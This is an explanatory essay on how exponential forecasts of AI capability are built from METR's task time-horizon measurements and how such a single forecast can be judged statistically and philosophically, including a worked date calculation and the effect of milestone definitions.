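# How to judge a single exponential forecast of AI capabilities

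## How an exponential forecast of AI capability is made

An exponential forecast of AI capability predicts when AI systems will be able to do something they cannot do yet. The forecaster collects measurements of past systems and fits a curve that grows by the same factor in every equal period. The forecaster then extends the curve beyond the last observation, which is called extrapolation, until it reaches a chosen level, called the milestone. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. The Indian Express reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off.

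Forecasters usually start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They look mainly at frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time of their release. Most benchmark scores are percentages of tasks solved, which are poorly suited to long extrapolations because they stop at 100. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's chart, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) add that models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than the last, so no common scale connects GPT-2 (2019) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). A forecast that spans years needs a scale that can measure both models and more capable ones.

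A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On an ordinary axis, the curve looks nearly flat for the first few years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024, and an exponential trend becomes a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, extended such a trend when he saw the density of components on computer chips double roughly every year and predicted that it would keep doubling.

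### Measuring a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues measure the length of a task by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, which is 50% unless otherwise stated.

The original suite held 170 tasks, each scored by a program. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script that converts it. One of the eight-hour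 tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do these tasks while being timed. They had about five years of experience on average, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating the times of others. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' success better, since human times are spread roughly evenly around their centre only on a logarithmic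 scale. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable human time. This mattered little in the original suite, which had 21 such tasks, but it matters more for the longest tasks in the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026, where only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human timings.

The models then attempt the same tasks. In the original study, each model tried each task about eight times. Software around the model, called a scaffold, lets it run commands and read the results. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If the scoring program returns a grade, METR sets the pass mark at a level of human performance.

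Success rates fall as tasks get longer. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the method, the best models of the day succeeded almost always on tasks of under four minutes and less than one time in ten on tasks of more than about four hours. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks down to near-certain failure on long ones. If p is the probability of success, t the length of the task and h the time horizon, the curve is

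p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how sharply success drops with length. In another form, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, the denominator is 2, and p is 50% whatever the value of β. The time horizon is therefore the point at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a β of 0.86. The curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 64-minute task, a 50% chance at 320 minutes, and a 20% chance at 1,600 minutes (nearly 27 hours). Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

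For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so nine variants of one puzzle together count as three tasks.

The horizon is set at 50% mostly because that level is the easiest to measure. A 99% horizon would depend on rare failures at short tasks, and one of the paper's main authors estimated in a later note for METR that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. METR's whole suite had fewer than that. A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human five hours. According to the same note, people often misread it as meaning that the model works on its own for five hours. When a model succeeds, it is usually much faster than the human.

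The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

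### From horizons to a growth rate

Each model now has one horizon and one release date. METR plots the points on a logarithmic scale and runs an ordinary linear regression, which draws the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points:

log2(horizon) = a + b × release date

Log2 is the logarithm to base 2, the number of times you must double 1 to reach a given number. With dates in days, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

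The first and last models in the series give a rough check on this result. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released a little over six years later, had one of about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, at a rate of about one every six months. The regression also includes all the frontier models in between and gives a slightly slower rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. They criticise the horizon estimates and propose others, but they do not challenge the growth itself.

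The interval around 207 days comes from a bootstrap. METR randomly draws task families, tasks and attempts from its own data, with replacement, and refits everything. It does this 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. The doubling time varies less than the uncertainty about single models would suggest, because a draw that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon and shifts the whole line upward without tilting it much. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar view in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

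Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as the milestone for their forecast. One reason was that the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable humans at month-long tasks would surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. The other was that new employees take about a month to settle in and start producing value for their employer, so a model with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new hire does. The forecast is narrower than Ngo's idea because it covers only software tasks.

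In March 2025, the paper's main forecast was that within five years AI systems would be capable of automating many software tasks that take a human a month, provided that the trend continued and carried over to real work. A later version, which includes o3, puts the central estimate at mid-2029. Its introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both ranges are based on the long-run trend. According to the paper, growth at the pace of 2024 and 2025 alone would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

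### The date formula

The arithmetic behind such dates fits in a few lines. Call the horizon on the starting date H₀, the starting date t₀ and the doubling time D. By a later date t the horizon has gone through (t − t₀)/D doublings, so

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

The forecaster wants the date on which H(t) equals the milestone M. Putting M on the left, dividing by H₀ and taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives log2(M/H₀) = (t − t₀)/D, and hence

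date = start + doubling time × log2(milestone / current level)

The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the milestone to the current level. A milestone 32 times the current level is five doublings away, because 2⁵ = 32.

Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts with OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. They use a doubling time of 218 days. A working month is about 257 times as long as 39 minutes, so the horizon must double about eight times to reach it. Eight doublings take about 4.8 years, which puts the forecast date for a one-month horizon in September 2029.

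They use the case to show that the doubling time matters more than the starting horizon. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the forecast would need one more doubling, a delay of 0.6 years. If the doubling time had been twice as long, all eight doublings would take twice the time, a delay of 4.8 years. Because the arrival date depends on the logarithm of the horizon, a tenfold error in the measurements would shift it by only about two years, as METR said in its announcement. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. An error in the growth rate matters more the further off the milestone is.

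### A forecast made in January 2026

Suppose someone had applied the formula in January 2026, using the figures METR published that month for its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had the longest horizon in the table, at 320 minutes (five hours and 20 minutes). METR gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (other periods give other values). The milestone is again 167 working hours, or 10,020 minutes.

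10,020 / 320 = 31.3

log2(31.3) = 4.97 doublings

4.97 × 131 days = about 650 days

Counting 650 days from 24 November 2025 leads to early September 2027. The steps on the way show what the forecast commits its maker to:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 h 20 min | 24 November 2025 |
| 1 | 10 h 40 min | early April 2026 |
| 2 | 21 h 20 min | mid-August 2026 |
| 3 | 42 h 40 min | late December 2026 |
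| 4 | 85 h 20 min | early May 2027 |
| 4.97 | 167 h | early September 2027 |

Because the forecast growth is exponential, half of the required increase in hours comes in the last four months. Even if the forecast is exactly on course in spring 2027, the hours reached by then would still look far below the final value on a linear axis.

Starting from a single model is a shortcut. The forecast date moves earlier if that model happens to test above the regression line, and later if it tests below. Starting instead from the line's height on the day of the forecast averages out the luck of individual models. With a doubling time of 131 days, the difference is seldom large. A model 40% above the line, for example, moves the date about two months earlier.

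The figure of 320 minutes also predates a correction. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained an extra term that penalised steep success curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explains that this raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and that removing the term lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, its horizon would be 256 minutes, and the formula would give a date about six weeks later at the same doubling time. METR has since changed the task suite too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. The January forecast keeps its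 original inputs, because changing them would make it a new forecast.

The September date depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail separately. Success on self-contained tasks that a program can score has to represent software work in general, and a doubling has to mean about the same at every task length, which Nguyen and Fithian doubt for lengths between two and 30 minutes. The milestone is also a choice. Requiring 80% success, or a month of an actual employee's job, would give a different date, and a horizon of 167 hours was well beyond anything METR's suite could test in early 2026, when it had no task longer than 30 hours. The formula keeps the doubling time at 131 days until the milestone is reached. It doesn't model the causes of growth, such as more computing power, better algorithms and the training of models to act over many steps, but the forecast holds only if their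 combined effect continues at the old pace. The formula also treats 320 minutes and 131 days as exact, although METR's own intervals run from 170 to 729 minutes for the horizon and from 107 to 161 days for the doubling time.

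## What can be judged without a rival forecast

Anyone who reads the January 2026 forecast will want to know whether METR's measurements support it. An argument from the philosophy of statistics leads to the answer that nobody can say:

1. Evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to an alternative.
2. The forecaster has offered a single hypothesis, that the time horizon doubles every 131 days until it reaches 167 hours.
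3. Therefore nobody can say that the measurements support this hypothesis.

The core idea of likelihoodism is that support is always relative. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists ask only whether the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and they answer with the ratio of the two likelihoods. The philosopher Elliott Sober defends a view of this kind. The statistician Richard Royall wrote that observations "have no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis H", in a passage that the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood)* (2014).

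A result that is very improbable under an assumption doesn't always count against that assumption. Suppose a model has an even chance on each of METR's 228 tasks and tries each one once. The exact list of tasks it solves then has a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁸. This can't count against the assumption of even chances, because every other possible list would be just as improbable.

Ordinary probabilities raise the same difficulty. The January forecast puts the longest horizon at 10 hours 40 minutes in early April 2026. If measured horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling (assumed here for illustration), the measured horizon of the best model at that date has a probability of about 0.3 of falling between nine and 12 hours. Such a result would favour the trend by ten to one over a rival hypothesis that gave it a probability of 0.03, but it would favour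 a rival that gave it 0.9 by three to one.

Mayo rejects likelihoodism, partly because she thinks learning that one hypothesis is less likely than another doesn't tell readers whether they have evidence for or against either. If the April result had a probability of 0.001 under the trend and 0.0001 under its rival, the ratio would again favor the trend by ten to one, but the result should worry anyone who believed in the trend.

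An exponential forecast also belongs to a family of hypotheses, one for every possible doubling time, which weakens the premise that there is only one hypothesis. METR's data support a doubling time of 131 days far better than one of 262. This comparison needs no second forecaster, but it assumes that growth is exponential. *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013), by the psychologist John Kruschke, makes the general point that fitting a model shows which parameter values are less bad than others, but not whether the least bad ones are any good. Readers can also supply a rival themselves, even a crude one such as the horizon staying at 320 minutes. The argument therefore shows that a claim of support is incomplete until someone names the alternative, but not that the measurements are worthless as evidence.

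### The catch-all hypothesis

Every forecast has at least one rival, which is the claim that it is false. This catch-all hypothesis covers every alternative, including those that nobody has thought of. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability when evidence comes in, seems to need nothing more. Write T for the trend, C for the catch-all and E for the evidence:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(C) × P(E | C)]

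P(T) is the prior, the probability before the evidence that the trend is right, and P(C), the probability that it is wrong, is 1 − P(T). P(T | E) is the posterior, the probability after the evidence that the trend is right. P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence if the trend is right, and P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if it is wrong.

Take a prior of 0.5 and let E be the April result, with its probability of 0.3 under the trend. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The posterior then depends entirely on the probability of the result under the catch-all:

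| P(E given the catch-all) | Calculation | Posterior for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.015) | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) | 0.25 |

A forecast can come out as very probable or as probably wrong with the same prior and the same measurement. If nothing limits P(E | C), the forecast's posterior probability can lie anywhere from 0.23 to 1.

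To pin the number down, the forecaster would have to average over all the alternatives, giving each a weight for its plausibility if the trend is false:

P(E | C) = w₁ × P(E | A₁) + w₂ × P(E | A₂) + …

The weights add up to 1 only if the list of alternatives is complete. The statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty in a debate with the Bayesian Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Anyone who assigns probabilities to hypotheses must be able to list every hypothesis that might explain the data, while likelihoods don't require a complete list. Salmon's *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990) calls the probability of evidence under the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, "utterly intractable" and argues that estimating it would mean predicting the future course of science.

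A forecaster can get a usable range for the posterior by giving unknown alternatives a small weight, but that weight is a guess about ideas nobody has had. Suppose that, if the trend is false, slower growth has a weight of 0.6 and gives the April result a probability of 0.1, while faster growth has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.2. The remaining 0.1 goes to a catch-all for everything nobody has thought of. Then P(E | C) lies between 0.12 and 0.22, and the posterior lies between 0.58 and 0.71. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn against treating the catch-all as a technical detail. They write that even if someone could calculate its likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

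Some of the missing alternatives are hard to see because the question assumes they are false. *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reprints an example from the same debate, the melting point of the element californium. A scientist can compute a probability distribution for it, but only on the condition that californium has a melting point. It might instead turn straight into gas, or soften gradually like glass. A distribution of dates for a 167-hour horizon similarly assumes that success will go on falling with task length, so that there is still a length at which models succeed half the time.

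Salmon's way out is to compare two theories and give up on the probability of either. Writing Bayes's theorem once for each theory and dividing one equation by the other gives

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

The sum that contains the catch-all is the denominator of both fractions, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. We can therefore tell which of two forecasts is more probable given the evidence, provided the priors can be defended. If there is only one forecast, we can compare it only with the catch-all, and the intractable term remains.

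### Finding a forecast wanting on its own

Many statisticians think that data can discredit a hypothesis without comparing it to a rival. Ronald Fisher's significance test, for example, produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis being tested is true. *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood* (Goodman, 1993) explains that Fisher used the p-value to measure the evidence from a single experiment about the credibility of that hypothesis.

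Suppose the best model in early April 2026 had a horizon of only five hours and 20 minutes. That would be one doubling below the forecast, or two standard deviations given the scatter assumed earlier. If the forecast is right, the probability of a gap at least that wide in either direction is about 0.05. To calculate this, the forecaster picks a feature of the data, here the distance from the forecast line, and adds up the probabilities of all results at least that far from the line. This avoids the trouble with tiny probabilities because the test doesn't use the probability of the exact result.

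George Box, another statistician, gave such tests a place beside Bayesian methods. He argued that science needs both estimation and criticism. Estimation means assuming that a model is true and working out what the data imply about its parameters, while criticism means checking whether the model could plausibly have produced data like these. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time is an estimate in this sense, since it shows how precisely the data determine the slope if growth is exponential. Bailey and Box (1980) argue in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that Bayesian conclusions about the parameters are appropriate only once checks have failed to discredit the model.

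In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) considers an investigator who is about to run ten trials and expects a success rate of around 20%, with about as much confidence as if 20 earlier trials had produced four successes. Before the trials start, these assumptions already imply a probability for every possible number of successes. Three successes would be unremarkable, since outcomes no more probable than three have a combined probability of 0.42. For eight successes, the same calculation gives 0.0013, which calls the assumptions into question. Applying Bayes's theorem does not reveal this conflict. It combines the expected 20% with the observed 80% into an estimate of 40%, which fits neither the earlier belief nor the new data.

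Gelman and Shalizi recommend a version of this check that uses simulation, called a posterior predictive check. To apply it to the January forecast, the forecaster draws a doubling time and a starting level from the range that the past measurements allow. A program then generates an artificial horizon for every AI model at its real release date, scattered around the line as widely as the fitted statistical model implies. After repeating both steps a few thousand times, the forecaster compares the artificial data sets with the real one, for example by checking whether the oldest and newest AI models lie above the line while those in between lie below it. If only two artificial data sets in 1,000 bend as much as the real one, a straight line on a logarithmic scale describes the past poorly. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to compare graphs, because a graph can also show how the statistical model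 fails.

They developed this view partly in their work on American elections. Their model of voting in the 50 states assumed that income had the same effect on the vote everywhere. When they graphed the survey answers against the fitted curves, the two didn't match, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of their models was true. They also give an example from physics. By the early 20th century, the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies had made it clear that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed to replace it.

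These examples refute the premise that evidence bears on a hypothesis only through comparison with a rival, at least where the evidence is unfavourable. Favourable evidence is harder to use. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that passing a check shows only that the data are unsurprising under the model. How much a pass is worth depends on how often a false model would also pass. Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error had there been one.

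Suppose a check passes a true trend 95% of the time. If it also passes 80% of false trends, a pass raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.54. If it passes just 20% of false trends, a pass raises the same prior to 0.83. Anyone who counts a pass as evidence for the forecast therefore has to estimate how often false trends pass, which requires describing the alternatives. No check on old data can distinguish the January forecast from the alternative that growth was exponential until January 2026 and slowed afterwards, because both give every earlier measurement the same probability.

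Some checks can't fail. An ordinary regression line makes the distances of the points above and below it cancel out, so a check of the average distance passes for any data. Critics complain that predictive checks have little power because they use the same data for fitting and checking. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) gives Andrew Gelman's answer, that low power just means the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. The forecaster therefore has to check something that the fit doesn't guarantee, such as curvature or the size of the scatter.

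Even a sensible check can miss an obvious fault, as Kruschke shows with 50 points that he generated from a curve. He fitted a straight line to them and measured curvature by comparing the two end points with the two in the middle. Data simulated from the straight-line model curved more than his points in 11.6% of cases, so the check did not reject the straight line by the usual standards. A few outliers had widened the scatter in the fitted model, which made the bend look like chance. When Kruschke added a curvature term to the model, he estimated it at 0.231, with a 95% interval of 0.201 to 0.258, so it was clearly different from zero. He also points out that analysts can keep trying new measures until one gives a small p-value if they want to reject a model, or stop at the first large one if they want to keep it.

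Kruschke concludes that a check without an alternative is "ambiguous and inconclusive", and that analysts should add the suspected fault to a larger model and estimate it. He agrees with Gelman and Shalizi that checks help analysts move beyond the models they started with. His example is a good reason to distrust a check that a model passes, but a clear failure still counts just as much against the model. For the horizon trend, his advice would mean fitting a line that can bend, which already introduces a rival curve shape.

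### The best of a bad lot

Finding rivals doesn't settle the matter either, even if the exponential forecast explains the past measurements better than all of them. Many philosophers accept inference to the best explanation, a rule that allows people to believe the best available explanation. Bas van Fraassen objected that people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so their choice may be the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, sets out the rule's unstated premise, that no explanation people have failed to think of is as good as the best one they have.

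In an example from Box, an investigator calculates probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 for three models, unaware of a fourth that the data make a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including the fourth model reduces the favourite's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001. The favourite is still 998 times as probable as either of its original rivals, so the first comparison was correct, but that comparison gave no reason to believe the favourite. Box adds that a predictive check would very likely have shown that the favourite was inadequate, and might have helped identify the fourth model.

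Salmon describes such a case from the history of astronomy. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which had a probability of one if Copernicus was right that the planets circle the sun, and zero under Ptolemy's system with the earth at the centre. The observation therefore decisively favours Copernicus over Ptolemy. But the phases also had a probability of one in Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun. Salmon also observes that in the 19th-century dispute over whether light was made of particles or waves, both theories, with hindsight, faced insuperable difficulties. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has built a general argument on cases of this kind, known as the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as their own did and that later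 scientists came to accept, so today's scientists are probably failing to think of such theories too.

Dellsén (2017), in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, divides the replies into those that revise the rule and those that defend it. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference*, revises it so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which usually happens late in an inquiry. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, goes further and denies that the justification for believing an explanation comes from comparing it with rivals at all. Others defend the rule by answering that no method of inference can choose a hypothesis nobody has proposed, so the objection is no special problem for this one. Dellsén thinks the rule's defenders still have much work to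 do.

Davey's condition is the most practical of these for a forecaster. It requires searching the alternatives that a competent person could easily find, which is demanding but possible. Meeting it would justify more confidence in the exponential forecast than beating one hand-picked rival would. Every method does share the weakness, but that gives no reason to think that the available forecasts include a good one.

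### Sorting the questions

Coherence is one of several things about the January forecast that can be judged without a rival. The date has to follow from the inputs, as it does here. The probabilities also have to be consistent. For example, the milestone can't have a 50% chance of arriving by September 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving by December. Kwa and colleagues give two different ranges for the one-month horizon, a discrepancy that a careful reader can spot from the paper alone.

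A reader can also check whether the forecaster has stated the assumptions and how far the date moves when one of them changes. Replacing the 131-day doubling time with either end of METR's interval moves the date to May 2027 or early February 2028. This doesn't show which doubling time is right or how probable the dates in between are.

Predictive checks can test the fit to known data, though a bad fit counts for more than a good one. Judging calibration requires a record of past forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of outcomes fall inside the ranges they gave an 80% chance. A forecast from one date can't show this, but applying the same method from ten earlier dates could. Neither test requires a rival forecast, although judging whether the method did better than a simple baseline forecast does.

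How strongly the measurements support the January forecast depends on which alternative it is compared with. Estimating the probability that the forecast is right also requires a prior and a figure for the catch-all, which covers every alternative not named. A forecaster who claims a 70% chance of a 167-hour horizon by September 2027 has assumed both, perhaps without noticing. Other people can judge the claim only if they know which alternatives the forecaster considered and how much probability the forecaster left for the rest.

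## What is measured, and what counts as reaching the milestone

The January 2026 forecast predicts exponential growth when progress is measured in hours. The same progress is a straight line or an S-shaped curve on other scales. Defining the milestone differently can also move the predicted date by more than a year.

### Exponential growth depends on the scale

A forecaster can record the horizon's base-2 logarithm, or the success rate on tasks of one fixed length, instead of the horizon in hours. The table extends the January forecast past its milestone, on the assumption that success falls with task length as in the earlier example, with a β of 0.86.

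| Doublings since November 2025 | Time horizon | Log2 of the horizon in hours | Success rate on 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 h | 2.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 21 h | 4.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 85 h | 6.4 | 36% |
| 6 | 341 h | 8.4 | 65% |
| 8 | 1,365 h | 10.4 | 86% |
| 10 | 5,461 h | 12.4 | 95% |

The horizon quadruples from row to row and its base-2 logarithm rises by two, while the success rate climbs fastest in the middle and then levels off. A success rate can't grow exponentially for long, since one that started at 5% and doubled every 131 days would pass 100% before the fifth doubling. The odds of success have no upper limit, and they grow exponentially here, by a factor of about 1.8 each time the horizon doubles.

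The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores have risen steadily for years. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 15 points would then mean an eightfold longer horizon. The same progress can therefore be linear when measured by the index and exponential when measured by the time horizon.

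The scale matters most when a forecaster chooses which curve to extend. On METR's original suite, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes in November 2025. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line through these two points reaches 167 hours in August 2027. On an ordinary axis, the line rises 250 minutes in just under a year and reaches 167 hours around 2063. Older models rule out the second line. It puts the horizon at zero in October 2024, but GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, could already complete four-minute tasks, according to METR figures cited in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

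A more basic objection is that general capability has no natural unit. Two one-metre rods laid end to end measure two metres, but nobody can join two AI models and get one that is twice as capable. Tests may only give us a ranking of models, in which case any scores that keep the same order are equally valid. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 could be replaced with 1, 10 and 100, or with 1, 1.1 and 1.11, without changing the ranking. Whether general capability grows exponentially would then depend on which scores we chose.

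This is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI is getting twice as capable every four months". It weakens the January forecast less, because that forecast needs only a scale on which past progress was regular and the milestone is recognisable. Relabelling the scale and the fitted curve together doesn't change the forecast date.

Human working time is a better scale than most for measuring AI capabilities. Kwa and colleagues proposed it to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. Hours have a true zero and can be added together. Employers also plan and pay for work in hours, so people who have never seen METR's tasks can understand what 167 hours of work means.

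Still, tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The note for METR quoted earlier gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. The price of a job should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found that it didn't correlate with the model's success rate, and the note's author doesn't know why. METR also found that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, a lag of about two years if horizons double every 131 days.

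### How the definition moves the date

If the milestone were a working year of about 2,000 hours instead of a month, it would be 12 times as long. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.6, so the forecast date would be 3.6 doublings, or about 470 days, later.

Requiring a higher success rate has a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on the original suite was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Its 50% horizon was nearly 11 times as long. If that ratio holds, 80% success on month-long tasks comes 3.4 doublings after 50% success, or about 450 days later.

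This ratio is larger than the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for most models. With a fivefold ratio, the delay would be 2.3 doublings. The ratio may be large partly because of how METR fits the success curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, and the point where it crosses 80% can move towards shorter tasks even though the model has become no worse at them.

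| Milestone | Extra doublings | Date at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 0 | early September 2027 |
| One month, 80% success, fivefold ratio | 2.3 | early July 2028 |
| One month, 80% success, ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4 | late November 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | 3.6 | mid-December 2028 |
| One year, 80% success, ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.0 | March 2030 |

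All five dates come from the same growth rate and starting horizon, so two forecasters could agree about the pace of AI progress and still publish dates two and a half years apart.

Even an 80% success rate may be too low for some uses. The METR author writes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or people can't easily check the work. Under the logistic curve with a β of 0.86, 98% success on month-long tasks would come 6.5 doublings after 50% success, in January 2030. That date is unreliable, because METR's suite has too few tasks to show whether the curve holds at such high success rates.

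It is also unclear what counts as a month-long task. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. The METR author thinks there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which a model goes back and forth with a person.

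The January milestone requires success on half of a varied set of tasks, so a few impressive projects don't settle whether AI has reached it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR staff member, describes AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or adapted a huge game to run on another system. These projects would take people many weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than expected from their measured horizons. The projects were also very precisely specified. If one such success were enough, AI might already have reached the milestone.

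### Human times and realistic tasks

METR estimates task lengths only from people's successful attempts. If someone gives up after eight hours, the task probably takes more than eight hours, so leaving out that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the January date forward by seven to ten weeks. The METR author replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

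The choice of people may matter more. METR's testers were skilled, but the author concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. At that speed, a task that takes METR's testers a month would take the expert about two days. If the milestone is a month of the expert's own time, reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, or about 435 more days.

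An error in the human times distorts the doubling time only if the error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a related worry, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR consistently misjudged the length of those tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

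Lee points out that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

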